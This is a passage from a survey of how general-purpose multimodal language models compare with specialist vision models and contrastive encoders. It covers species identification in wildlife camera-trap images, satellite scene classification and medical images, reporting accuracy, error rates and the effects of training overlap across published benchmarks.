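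Nanduri, Ogundare and Anderson (2026) examine a shift within one continent in *Intra-African Geographic Domain Shift in Wildlife Camera Trap Species Classification*. According to Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues, the paper compares specialist and retrieval-based models under different image conditions but doesn't include general-purpose multimodal language models. It therefore can't show whether such models would perform better when moved from one African site to another.

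### Do larger models do better?

The results for 8-billion-parameter models are weak evidence of how the largest ones perform, and other evidence is scarce. The review *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (2026) covers 201 studies of AI for camera traps, of which only seven used vision-language or foundation models.

In April 2026, Alencar and colleagues published what appears to be the most recent test of large proprietary models. They used about 10,000 Snapshot Serengeti images of nine common kinds of animal, including lions, zebras, elephants and birds, and listed all nine in the prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 75.9%, GPT-4o 68.7% and CLIP 45.6%. Without any task-specific training, Gemini matched BLIP, a smaller and older image-text model that scored 75.2% after fine-tuning on labelled images from other cameras in the same park.

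This is a promising result on an easy version of the task. Nine distinctive animals are far easier to tell apart than 96 species, and the test left out rare animals. The images have been public since 2015, and the team notes that GPT may have been trained on them. Both proprietary models date from 2024. There seems to be no comparable test of the frontier models of 2026, so we don't know whether they have caught up with BioCLIP on long lists of species.

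A practical system also has to recognise pictures without any animal, which make up about 76% of Snapshot Serengeti because moving vegetation often triggers the camera. In a separate test, GPT-4o spotted 76.4% of the animals and correctly dismissed 94.9% of the empty pictures, while Gemini spotted 95.4% of the animals but dismissed only 71.2% of the empty pictures. In 1,000 typical Serengeti pictures, GPT-4o would miss about 57 of the 240 with animals. Gemini would miss only 11, but it would report an animal in about 219 empty pictures.

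### When a list of local species helps

Ecologists usually know which species live near a camera, and they can restrict the model to those names. For a contrastive encoder, this can't turn a correct answer into a wrong one as long as the right species stays on the list, because its name already had the highest similarity score and removing other names doesn't change the remaining scores. A language model could still switch from a correct answer to a wrong one, because the list is part of the prompt and changing it can change the probability of every answer.

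The tests of small models show why a shorter list could still help them. In the first, 100-image version of the larger test, only 55 of the 96 listed species appeared, and 19.3% of the language models' answers named one of the other 41. A list of the 55 species would have ruled out those errors, although the models might have replaced some with other wrong names. Providing the long list did not reliably help. For three of the four models, the set of images determined whether the closed-world or the open-world prompt gave higher accuracy.

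Even a good list of local species is not enough for accurate identification at many sites. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave BioCLIP 2 the list of species for each of 546 cameras. Its accuracy, averaged equally across species, was above 90% at 161 cameras but between 50% and 80% at 162 others. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the main test excluded both species with fewer than ten images in a given period and images in which MegaDetector's animal detections had low confidence.

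Fine-tuning a model on a camera's past images can make it worse at identifying animals in later ones. On 20 of the cameras, BioCLIP 2 averaged 75.8% without fine-tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning on all earlier images from the same camera, it averaged 53.2% on images from the following period. Jeon and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of images for some species and to changes in animals and backgrounds from one period to the next. When they trained fewer of the model's weights and corrected for the imbalance between species, the average rose to 82.2%.

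A list of local species helps most when the model's main errors are naming animals from elsewhere. It does not help separate two similar deer species that share a forest, and it causes errors when an animal missing from the list appears, such as an invasive species. A contrastive encoder must then label the animal as one of the listed species, and a language model that follows its instructions will do the same unless the prompt also allows "none of these".

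## Can they classify satellite and aerial scenes?

Classifying satellite and aerial images means naming the land cover, such as forest or water, or the land use, such as an airport or a school. In the broad comparisons, the best general-purpose model misclassified about two-thirds of the fMoW satellite images. In newer tests, general-purpose multimodal language models do well on sharp aerial photographs with obvious classes, where they match or beat several multimodal models built for satellite images. On coarser images, the best contrastive encoders adapted to satellite data are at least as accurate as the general-purpose models. Specialist models also have a large lead on some data from sensors that record more than visible light.

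### How overhead images differ from web photographs

Most web photographs show things from the side and at close range. From above, a school and an office block may both look like flat grey roofs beside a car park.

Resolution also varies widely between datasets. In UC Merced, a set of aerial photographs, one pixel covers about 0.3 metres of ground, so a car is around 15 pixels long. In EuroSAT, a ten-class set of images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, one pixel covers 10 metres, so a car is too small to make out and a house fills roughly one pixel.

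Satellites also record light that people cannot see. Sentinel-2 images have 12 spectral bands, including near-infrared and shortwave infrared, which help distinguish water, living plants and bare soil. Most general models accept only red, green and blue, so a user has to discard the other bands or turn them into coloured pictures.

The same class can look different across regions. Farmland may be many small plots in one country and a few huge rectangular fields in another, and roofs and street layouts also vary.

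Some classes depend on facts that a picture barely shows. In *Zero-Shot Multi-Spectral Learning*, Mallya, Gigi and colleagues (2025) cite EuroSAT's "annual crop" and "permanent crop", which are hard to tell apart without labelled examples of each. Vague class names can also cause errors, even when the scene is clear. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Foundation Models for Geospatial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, assigned no images to the classes "center" and "commercial".

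### GPT-4V's early results

*Good at captioning, bad at counting* (Zhang and Wang, January 2024) was one of the first broad tests of GPT-4V on Earth-observation images. With all the classes listed in the prompt, GPT-4V correctly classified 19% of 2,000 fMoW images, slightly below its scores in the two broad comparisons, and 73% of 1,000 images from PatternNet, a set of sharp pictures from Google's satellite maps.

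Zhang and Wang attribute the good PatternNet result to high resolution and clear labels. The labels probably matter more, since the original fMoW images are about as sharp, at roughly 0.5 metres per pixel. Before the test, the researchers changed some PatternNet labels so that no two classes overlapped. They did not change the fMoW labels, and GPT-4V confused "airport", "airport hangar" and "airport terminal". It also labelled many car parks, schools, places of worship and offices as "multi-unit residential", because these often stand among housing. Even on PatternNet, it often mistook nursing homes for ordinary residential areas.

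A third dataset, BigEarthNet, consists of Sentinel-2 images that can each have several correct labels. GPT-4V's average F1 score was 0.38, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.39 by repeating every option for every image. An F1 score of about 0.4 on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise land cover.

### General and specialised models under one protocol

Developers soon built multimodal language models for satellite images, usually by training a general model on questions and answers about such images. GeoChat and RS-LLaVA, for example, build on LLaVA. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Remote Sensing Image Understanding* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, July 2026) compared six of these specialised models with GPT-4o and a range of open general models.

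Earlier papers used different prompts and scoring rules, so the team standardised both. The team ran every model without further training and used the same prompt template for each task, with a strict answer format. The models always chose the most probable next token, and one program cleaned up all the answers. These details can change a score because a simple text comparison may mark a correct answer wrong if it ends in a full stop.

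The scene-classification test used four datasets: AID, which has 30 classes of aerial scene; WHU-RS19, which has 19 classes in very sharp images; EuroSAT; and AID-multi, which gives each AID image several labels. The table shows accuracy for one of the strongest open general models and two specialised ones.

| Model | Type | AID | WHU-RS19 | EuroSAT | AID-multi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | General | 72.5% | 92.4% | 53.2% | 60.0% |
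| GeoChat | Satellite | 68.7% | 90.3% | 35.4% | 41.1% |
| RS-LLaVA | Satellite | 66.8% | 81.5% | 50.4% | 57.7% |

GeoChat stayed close to InternVL3.5 on the two sets of sharp images but fell far behind on the other two, EuroSAT and AID-multi. RS-LLaVA trailed InternVL3.5 by only 2 to 3 points on EuroSAT and AID-multi but fell far behind on the sharp images. GeoLLaVA-8K, a specialised model trained on very large images, did poorly on most datasets. GPT-4o had the best overall results among the models the team ran, although InternVL3.5 and another open general model, GLM-4.6V-Flash, beat it on WHU-RS19.

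Ma and colleagues conclude that the advantage of specialised models becomes less evident under a unified protocol, but they did not test the strongest specialised models under it. The high scores in the literature, such as 92.3% on AID for SkySenseGPT and 91.3% for LHRS-Bot, come from the developers' own papers. GeoChat, which has both kinds of score, reached 68.7% on AID in the new test, compared with 72.0% in *GeoChat* (2023), the paper that introduced it. That 3-point drop is too small to suggest that the protocol alone would erase a 20-point lead.

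Training overlap could explain more of that lead. The team's audit found that some specialised models had trained on the classification datasets used in the test, while the training data for others was not fully disclosed. The team rated the risk of overlap as medium to high for all four datasets. These ratings describe possible exposure, so they don't show how much it affected any particular score.

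The same study includes a test with less risk of overlap. LHRS-Bench consists of 690 multiple-choice questions about 108 images that its creators collected separately from Google Earth. Its questions about the identity of objects and places are the closest to classification:

| Model | Type | Identity questions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | General | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | General | 75.2% |
| Geo-R1 | Satellite | 71.9% |
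| ZoomEarth | Satellite | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | General | 70.5% |
| RS-LLaVA | Satellite | 50.2% |
| GeoChat | Satellite | 43.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | General | 39.8% |
| GeoLLaVA-8K | Satellite | 36.4% |

The specialised models that do well here, Geo-R1 and ZoomEarth, both started from Qwen2.5-VL, a much stronger general model than LLaVA-1.5. GeoChat scores slightly higher than LLaVA-1.5 and far lower than newer general models. So the age of the underlying model seems to matter more than satellite training, at least on this small set of images.

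### Contrastive encoders adapted to satellite images

*Spectrally Distilled Representations Aligned with Instruction-Augmented LLMs for Satellite Imagery* (Do, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more negative conclusion about language models. It introduces SATtxt, a contrastive encoder for satellite images, and compares it zero-shot with other encoders and two specialised multimodal language models, GeoChat and EarthDial. The tests used EuroSAT, BigEarthNet and ForestNet, a dataset about the causes of deforestation in Indonesia.

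| Model | Type | Input | EuroSAT | BigEarthNet | ForestNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoChat | Language model | Visible light | 35.0% | 24.2% | 6.3% |
| EarthDial | Language model | Extra bands | 63.3% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| CLIP | Contrastive | Visible light | 46.9% | 54.9% | 8.3% |
| RemoteCLIP | Contrastive | Visible light | 34.0% | 52.3% | 8.5% |
| GeoRSCLIP | Contrastive | Visible light | 52.9% | 58.8% | 8.3% |
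| SkyCLIP | Contrastive | Visible light | 51.3% | 52.9% | 10.8% |
| DOFA-CLIP | Contrastive | Visible light | 67.6% | 59.0% | 13.6% |
| SATtxt | Contrastive | Visible light | 73.4% | 60.2% | 17.6% |

The team writes that generative models transfer poorly to satellite categories and that contrastive encoders do better, especially those adapted to satellite images. This claim is too broad, though it holds for GeoChat and the best encoders. On EuroSAT, EarthDial, helped by the extra bands, beats CLIP and three of its satellite versions. One of those versions, RemoteCLIP, scores 13 points below the original CLIP.

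The other two datasets separate the models less clearly. ForestNet is usually divided into 12 classes, so chance is 8.3%, and several models scored about that. For BigEarthNet, the researchers turned the task into a yes-or-no decision for each class. If the scores are plain accuracy over those decisions, random guessing would score 50%, so even SATtxt's 60.2% is modest.

SATtxt's training probably suited these tests well. It was first trained to predict, from visible light alone, the features that another model extracts from all the spectral bands. It was then trained to match those features with captions encoded by a language model, Llama 3.1. The training set contained about a million 12-band images from Sentinel-2, the satellites that also supplied EuroSAT and BigEarthNet. The test images were new to SATtxt but came from the same sensor, at the same resolution, as its training images.

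RemoteCLIP scored only 34.0% on EuroSAT when it classified images by comparing them with the class names, but a linear probe trained on its image features with labelled EuroSAT images reached 96.2%. CLIP's accuracy rose from 46.9% to 92.0% with the same method. Both encoders' image features therefore contain the information needed to separate the ten classes.

This study and the July comparison agree where they overlap, with GeoChat scoring 35.0% on EuroSAT in one and 35.4% in the other. Their conclusions differ mainly because they tested different models. Do and colleagues included no general-purpose multimodal language model, while the July comparison of scene classification included no contrastive encoder. A weak result for GeoChat, which builds on a language model from 2023, is therefore little evidence of how well GPT-4o or Gemini would perform.

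Training overlap also affects contrastive encoders. *Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Multi-Retrieval* (November 2026) points out that RemoteCLIP trained on images included in AID, so its AID score is not zero-shot. The paper's own encoder, adapted from SigLIP 2, was more accurate than earlier specialised encoders and general ones on four of five satellite benchmarks.

Labelled training images make the choice of model much less important. Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSJEV*, fine-tuned many models on 20% of the AID images and tested them on the rest. Qwen3-VL reached 95.7%, OpenCLIP 95.5% and ResNet-101, a conventional image classifier, 92.2%. GeoChat reached only 73.8%, but it reached 90.2% on another dataset, so its training on AID may have gone badly. The training and test images came from the same dataset, so these results don't show how accurate the fine-tuned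 models would be on a new one.

### Extra bands or a better prompt?

Kim, Mallya and Angelova (2026), in *Unlocking Multi-Spectral Data for Multi-Modal Models*, tried to give Gemini 2.5 the missing bands without retraining it. They converted the bands into five extra pictures and explained in the prompt how they had made each one. Several of the pictures show an index, a ratio calculated for every pixel. Two common ones are the vegetation index (NDVI) and the water index (NDWI):

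$$\text{NDVI} = \frac{\text{NIR} - \text{Red}}{\text{NIR} + \text{Red}} \qquad \text{NDWI} = \frac{\text{Green} - \text{NIR}}{\text{Green} + \text{NIR}}$$

NIR is the brightness in near-infrared light. Healthy leaves reflect this light strongly and water absorbs most of it, so the first index is high over plants and the second is high over water. Given only visible-light images, Gemini mistook a river for a highway in one EuroSAT example and labelled a forest as "sea lake" in another. It got both right with the extra pictures and a more detailed prompt.

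On EuroSAT, Gemini scored 66.3% with visible light alone and 69.1% with the extra pictures. Adding descriptions of easily confused classes raised the score to 70.7%. The best score, 72.7%, came from a prompt that told the model to propose several classes, check each against the pictures and then decide. The researchers wrote the class descriptions after looking at common errors, so the 70.7% may be slightly too high if those errors came from the test images.

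On a subset of BigEarthNet, the prompt seems to have helped Gemini more than the extra bands did. With the basic prompt, the extra pictures raised the F1 score from 0.410 to 0.479. With the propose-and-check prompt, Gemini scored 0.529 from visible light alone and 0.534 with all the pictures, so the prompt achieved almost the whole improvement without any infrared data.

Gemini scores 66.3%, well above the 59.9% that Kim and colleagues list for a large CLIP model and close to DOFA-CLIP's 67.6%. SATtxt scores 73.4% from visible light, slightly higher than Gemini's best score. These comparisons across papers are rough, because CLIP's score on EuroSAT differs by 13 points between the two papers, probably because of the model size or the prompt. Gemini 2.5 dates from 2025, so the frontier models of late 2026 may do better.

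Specialised models did much better than GPT-4o on two datasets with more technical classes. *Earth-OneVision* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 15.5% on So2Sat LCZ42, whose classes are "local climate zones" such as compact high-rise districts, while three specialised models scored 59% to 61%. On TreeSatAI, a tree-species dataset, GPT-4o scored 16.7% and the paper's own model scored 56.2%. The specialised models may have trained on images from the same datasets, which would explain part of the gap.

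### Different scenes that look alike to CLIP

Many multimodal language models use CLIP or a similar encoder to read images. In *A Vision Centric Remote Sensing Benchmark*, Adejumo, Xiao and colleagues (2025) investigated what happens when CLIP gives nearly the same vector to two visibly different satellite images. They found 95 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained without text. They wrote 300 questions about these pairs to create a benchmark called RSMMVP.

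The questions are about details such as the number, position, direction or colour of objects. About 29% ask the model to detect or classify an object. A model gets credit only if it answers the same question correctly for both images in a pair, so it can't score by always giving the same answer.

| Model | Pairs answered correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 32% |
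| RS-LLaVA, 7 billion | 26% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | 22% |
| GeoChat, 7 billion | 16% |

Six people averaged 91.7% on the benchmark. The researchers had revised questions that several participants got wrong, which will have raised this figure a little. Because the pairs came from GeoChat's training data, they had also retrained GeoChat without the test images.

Scoring in pairs gives lower numbers than ordinary accuracy. If a model answers each question correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets both right with probability *p*². GPT-4o's 45.3% would then correspond to answering about 67% of individual questions correctly. With only 150 scored pairs, GPT-4o's margin of error is about ±8 points, and RS-LLaVA's lead over the smaller LLaVA is six pairs.

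Adejumo and colleagues attribute the errors to CLIP-based encoders. The benchmark shows that the models miss details people can see, but it can't isolate the cause because it has no comparison set of pairs that CLIP distinguishes. The larger LLaVA-1.5 model scored 10 points higher than the smaller one with the same CLIP encoder, so the language model evidently matters too. RSMMVP is also a test of question answering, and a model could miscount the aircraft in a picture and still correctly label it "airport".

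### A new region or year, or just a new dataset?

GeoChat's accuracy falls from 68.7% on AID to 35.4% on EuroSAT. Because the two datasets differ in sensor, resolution, classes and labelling rules, this drop doesn't show how accuracy changes in a new region. To measure the effect of region or year, researchers would have to keep those factors fixed and change only where or when the images were taken.

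fMoW comes closest to allowing this, because it records the region and year of each image. Zhang and Wang cite a fine-tuned CLIP model that scored 74% on held-out images from the same period as its training data and 49% on the out-of-distribution test, which uses later images. Even this 25-point gap may not be purely an effect of time. If the 49% is accuracy in the worst region, the usual WILDS measure for fMoW, part of the gap comes from the change of measure.

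GPT-4V's 19% can't be split in the same way because Zhang and Wang drew their 2,000 images from both test sets and published one combined score. They did break down results by location for a different task, in which GPT-4V had to pick the name of an American landmark from five options. It was right 67% of the time and tended to do better in coastal states. But the test had only 602 landmarks nationwide, and GPT-4V scored 100% in inland Iowa and South Dakota, so some of the differences between states are probably noise. A landmark's fame may also matter, since a model can name a well-known stadium using text in its training data, or the lettering on the pitch, without being any better at recognising land use in that state.

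The missing measurement for general models would be easy to make. Researchers could run a current model on fMoW with one fixed prompt and report its accuracy separately for each region and year, with enough images from Africa and other sparsely covered regions to give reliable figures.

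## How do they compare with specialists on medical images?

In the 2023 and 2024 tests described earlier, general-purpose multimodal language models scored close to chance on most medical datasets. Newer models are clearly better than chance on some tasks involving chest X-rays, skin lesions, tissue slides and retinal photographs. The strongest specialist model usually still beats them, but weaker ones often do not. Both kinds of model can lose a lot of accuracy on images from a new source.

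A high score on one collection of images shows only that a model often agrees with the labels there. Researchers need to test it on images from several hospitals to show that its accuracy is stable, and they need evidence that doctors or patients do better with it to show that it is clinically useful. Most of the studies below measure accuracy on a benchmark, a few also test stability, and none measures benefit to patients.

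### Why the same disease looks different elsewhere

To examine tissue, a laboratory cuts it into thin slices and stains them, usually with haematoxylin and eosin. These dyes colour cell nuclei blue or purple and most other tissue pink. Laboratories differ in how thickly they cut, how strongly they stain and which scanner they use, so the same cancer can look darker or pinker at one hospital than at another. Software can standardise the colours, but differences in slice thickness, cutting angle and scanner optics still affect the image.

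Patients also differ between hospitals. A model trained mostly on images of adult chests may do badly at a children's hospital, and one trained mostly on pale skin may do badly on dark skin. Disease is also less common in screening programmes, where most people are healthy, than in specialist clinics. Moving to a new hospital often changes several of these things at once, which makes it hard to tell why accuracy fell.

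### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

When a disease is rare, a model can be right about most people by calling everyone healthy. Medical studies therefore report accuracy separately for people with and without the disease:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN + FP}$$

As in the F1 formula, TP counts the cases found, FN the cases missed and FP the false alarms. TN counts the people correctly cleared.

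A test by Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, shows how far apart two models can be. The team asked each model whether 1,500 chest X-rays showed pulmonary oedema, which is fluid in the lungs. Half of them did. GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 4.3% and a specificity of at least 97.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a sensitivity of 97.3% and a specificity of 24.1%. Suppose both kept these rates in a hospital where 50 of 1,000 patients have oedema:

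| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Always "no oedema" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with oedema found, of 50 | 2 | 49 | 0 |
| False alarms among the other 950 | At most 22 | 721 | 0 |
| Accuracy | At least 93% | 28% | 95% |

GPT-5.4 scores very well on accuracy but misses 48 of the 50 patients with oedema. Gemini finds nearly all of them, but only about 6% of the patients it flags have oedema, compared with 56% in the balanced test. Gemini behaves the same way in both settings, but far fewer of its positive answers are correct when the disease is rare.

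The third measure, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), describes how well a model ranks images. It is the probability that a random image with the disease gets a higher score than a random image without it, counting ties as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{+} > s_{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s_{+} = s_{-})$$

An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Haupt and colleagues calculated the scores from each model's stated confidence. An answer of "absent" with 60% confidence became a score of 0.40, and "absent" with 95% confidence became 0.05. GPT-5.4's AUC for oedema was 0.836, higher than Gemini's 0.745, so its confidence contained useful information even though it nearly always answered "absent". A hospital could find more patients by lowering the threshold for raising an alarm, but it would need its own labelled images to choose that threshold.

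### Chest X-rays

The same study covered two other findings, an enlarged heart and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), with 1,500 X-rays for each. GPT-5.4 had the highest AUC on all three findings, from 0.836 to 0.883. Claude Opus 4.5 ranged from 0.698 to 0.761 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.745 to 0.770. Yet GPT-5.4 detected only 29% of the enlarged hearts and 42% of the effusions. Claude's balance between missed cases and false alarms depended on the finding. It detected 87.6% of the oedema cases and 39.6% of the effusions.

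Haupt and colleagues did not run a specialist model on these images. They cite an older one, CheXNeXt, for context. It had AUCs of 0.831 for an enlarged heart, 0.924 for oedema and 0.901 for effusion on a different dataset. GPT-5.4's AUCs are close to those on two of the three findings, but the images and labels differ too much to rank the models.

The test was also somewhat artificial because it excluded patients who had more than one of the three findings, while patients with heart failure often have several. All the X-rays came from CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford, so the models may have trained on some of them.

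Exam questions can be even less informative about how well a model reads images. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* reports that scores rose from 45% for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 to 70% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But GPT-5.1 did not score significantly better with the images than without them, so its score mostly reflects what it could work out from the text.

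### Skin lesions

*GPT Fusion* (Frederickson, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and two specialist models on 1,009 lesions from a public collection called Derm7pt. Neither specialist had trained on this collection, so the images came from a new source for both. One specialist was a single network trained to distinguish 48 skin diagnoses. The other averaged 90 trained networks and had won a competition for detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

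| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 60.6% | 63.4% | 0.750 |
| Single network (ResNet-50) | 67.2% | 72.3% | 71.1% | 0.743 |
| 90-network ensemble | 85.2% | 88.0% | 87.3% | 0.924 |

These figures imply that about a quarter of the lesions were melanomas. A model that always answered "not melanoma" would therefore have had about 75% accuracy, higher than both GPT-5.5 and the single network. GPT-5.5 and the single network had about the same AUC, and the ensemble's was much higher.

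The result also depended on the task. GPT-5.5 separated all malignant lesions from benign ones better than the single network did (AUC 0.806 versus 0.760), but not as well as the ensemble (0.859). The single network was better at naming the type of lesion, doing so correctly 53.6% of the time, compared with 42.7% for GPT-5.5.

The team also gave GPT-5.5 the two specialists' outputs instead of the images and asked it to combine them. For melanoma, this only matched the ensemble (0.923 to 0.924). For malignancy in general, it raised the AUC from 0.859 to 0.894. The team did not compare this with a simple statistical combination of the two specialists, which might have done just as well.

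### Tissue slides

In *DALPHIN*, Lems, Moonemans and colleagues (2026) make the most careful comparison with human experts. They collected 300 cases covering 130 diagnoses from hospitals and laboratories in six countries, and they keep the answers on a server so that developers cannot train on them. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and PathChat+, a multimodal language model trained for pathology. Thirty-one pathologists also took part, and a specialist in the relevant field reviewed 115 of the cases.

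PathChat+ was best at naming the diagnosis, followed by Gemini and then GPT-5. On multiple-choice questions written for each case, the three models scored between 74.3% and 77.7%, with no significant differences between them. PathChat+ did not differ significantly from the experts on four of six tasks, Gemini on two and GPT-5 on one. This doesn't show that the models are as good as the experts on those tasks, because 115 cases are too few to detect small differences.

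GPT-5 and Gemini tended to make opposite kinds of error. GPT-5 labelled 33.5% of malignant tumours as benign, compared with 8.9% for Gemini and 10.8% for PathChat+. Gemini labelled 19.6% of benign tumours as malignant, compared with 10.7% for GPT-5 and 16.1% for PathChat+.

In the X-ray results, GPT-5.4 missed disease and Gemini raised false alarms. *Comparative evaluation of multimodal large language models for diagnostic accuracy* found the same pattern in children's heart traces. Gemini 3 had a sensitivity of 79.9% and a specificity of 36.7%, while ChatGPT's were 47.9% and 76.7%. But this pattern is not fixed for either model family. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis* reported that ChatGPT-5 had a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 12.5% on dental X-rays. Anyone using a model for a new task therefore has to measure both error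 rates again.

Some pathology models do worse than PathChat+. In *EviPathBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash recognised 63.5% of small image patches, where chance is 25%. Of two multimodal language models trained for pathology, Patho-R1 scored 20% to 22% and Quilt-LLaVA scored about 7%. Quilt-LLaVA's score is so far below chance that many of its answers probably matched none of the options.

Whole slides are harder than selected patches, because a slide can contain billions of pixels and the model has to find the relevant part. In *Navigating Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models* (2025), GPT-5 could move around a slide and zoom in. On a test with 30 types of cancer, this raised its balanced accuracy (its accuracy averaged over the cancer types) from 15.5% with patches to 32.3%. The pathology chat model Patho-R1 scored about 5%, where chance is 3.3%.

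### What medical training adds

MedGemma and MedSigLIP, which Google released in 2025, show how much medical training can change a general model. Google first trained SigLIP's image encoder on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs, nearly all of them tissue patches, to produce the contrastive encoder MedSigLIP (*MedGemma Technical Report*, 2025). It then attached this encoder to the language model Gemma 3 and continued training on medical images and text to produce MedGemma.

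The table compares the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma with the Gemma 3 model of the same size and with Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three were tested zero-shot. The X-ray scores are macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the others are accuracy in percent.

| Test | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert X-rays, 5 findings | 48.1 | 32.6 | 37.0 |
| ChestX-ray14, 3 findings | 50.1 | 32.0 | 39.2 |
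| Tissue patches, 4 to 9 options | 69.8 | 37.1 | 42.7 |
| Skin conditions, 4 options | 71.8 | 52.5 | 81.0 |
| Diabetic eye disease, 5 grades | 64.9 | 14.4 | 27.7 |

Google counts only the two X-ray collections as out of distribution, because it did not use them at any stage of developing MedGemma. Medical training added 15.5 and 18.1 points on these collections, which is good evidence that the benefit carries over to other chest X-ray collections. Model size does not explain the gains, since the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored lower than the small Gemma 3 on both.

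The larger gains on tissue and retinal images are weaker evidence about distribution shift. MedGemma was trained on almost 200,000 retinal photographs from EyePACS, which also supplied the retinal test. Skin conditions are the exception to MedGemma's lead, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 9 points higher. The skin images are private, so Gemini is unlikely to have seen them, but the wrong answer options were conditions chosen at random and may have been easy to rule out.

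Labels can affect scores as much as the choice of model. On MIMIC-CXR, a third X-ray collection, MedGemma scored 88.9 on one test set and 40.5 on another. The first used labels that radiologists had checked and left out uncertain ones, while the second counted missing and uncertain labels as negative. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 85.8 to 31.9 between the same two sets. MedGemma's macro-F1 of 48 on CheXpert therefore doesn't mean that it gets half of the X-rays wrong.

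Medical training did not prepare MedGemma for every new dataset. Its F1 score (weighted by class size) was only 32.8 on CRC100k, a set of colorectal tissue patches it had not seen. Fine-tuning on labelled patches from that dataset raised the score to 94.5, close to the 97.3 of the specialist model Virchow. On X-rays for detecting a collapsed lung, fine-tuning raised the F1 score from 59.7 to 71.5, compared with 72.5 for a specialist model. These fine-tuned scores do not measure performance on an unfamiliar source.

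Google also tested MedSigLIP without the language model, zero-shot and with a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on its image features). The scores are AUCs, and the last column shows the score of a linear probe on an older Google encoder built for that field.

| Task | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Older field-specific encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 skin conditions | 0.851 | 0.881 | 0.843 |
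| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 0.759 | 0.857 | Not available |
| 8 tissue tasks, average | 0.870 | 0.878 | 0.897 |

Labels helped most with the retinal grades, probably because words such as "mild" and "moderate" describe a picture less precisely than a disease name does. On average, labels made little difference on the tissue tasks, where the probe did worse than zero-shot on four and better on the other four. On chest X-rays, MedSigLIP averaged 0.844 zero-shot, compared with 0.824 for Google's earlier chest encoder.

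Medical contrastive encoders vary widely in accuracy. Bappy, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Expandable Modality Experts for Medical Vision–Language Learning*, tested four existing encoders zero-shot on the skin lesions of HAM10000 and found balanced accuracies from 17.8% to 38.9%. Their own encoder reached 81.9%. Oddly, this is higher than the 79.7% it reached with a linear probe trained on labelled lesions, perhaps because its training pairs already included very similar images and labels. The result is therefore weak evidence about unfamiliar lesions.

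### Retinal photographs from a second source

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. In *Comparative Analysis of General-Purpose vs. Domain-Specific Multimodal Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, Nouyed, Al-Mamun and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell affected eyes from healthy ones. They first used 516 photographs from IDRiD, an Indian dataset, all taken with one type of camera, and then a second public dataset, DeepDRiD. The specialists included RETFound and EyeCLIP, two encoders trained on eye images. The team adapted these two and MedSigLIP to IDRiD by fine-tuning or with a linear probe, but did not retrain them for DeepDRiD.

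Accuracy is a poor way to compare the models on DeepDRiD. The team tested the language models on a sample in which 67% of the eyes were affected, but tested the specialists on the full set, where the published rates imply that about 55% were. The table therefore shows the average of each model's sensitivity and specificity, which removes the effect of disease frequency. Random guessing would score 50%.

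| Model | How it was used | IDRiD | DeepDRiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Zero-shot | 83.5% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Zero-shot | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | Zero-shot | 85.9% | 81.6% |
| MedSigLIP | Fine-tuned | 95.7% | 80.0% |
| MedSigLIP | Linear probe | 94.0% | 83.9% |
| EyeCLIP | Fine-tuned | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| EyeCLIP | Linear probe | 86.5% | 59.5% |
| RETFound | Fine-tuned | 78.1% | 49.6% |
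| RETFound | Linear probe | 84.1% | 67.7% |

On IDRiD, the fine-tuned MedSigLIP was clearly best. On DeepDRiD, it performed about as well as MedGemma, which had not been adapted to either dataset. Also on that dataset, Gemini performed about as well as the fine-tuned EyeCLIP. RETFound failed after fine-tuning, labelling almost every eye as diseased.

The specialists' drop on DeepDRiD is probably due in part to their having learned the peculiarities of IDRiD, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini also lost 14 and 17 points without any training on IDRiD in this study. DeepDRiD may be harder, or the general models may have seen IDRiD images during pretraining. MedGemma lost only 4 points, possibly because it had been trained on retinal photographs from elsewhere.

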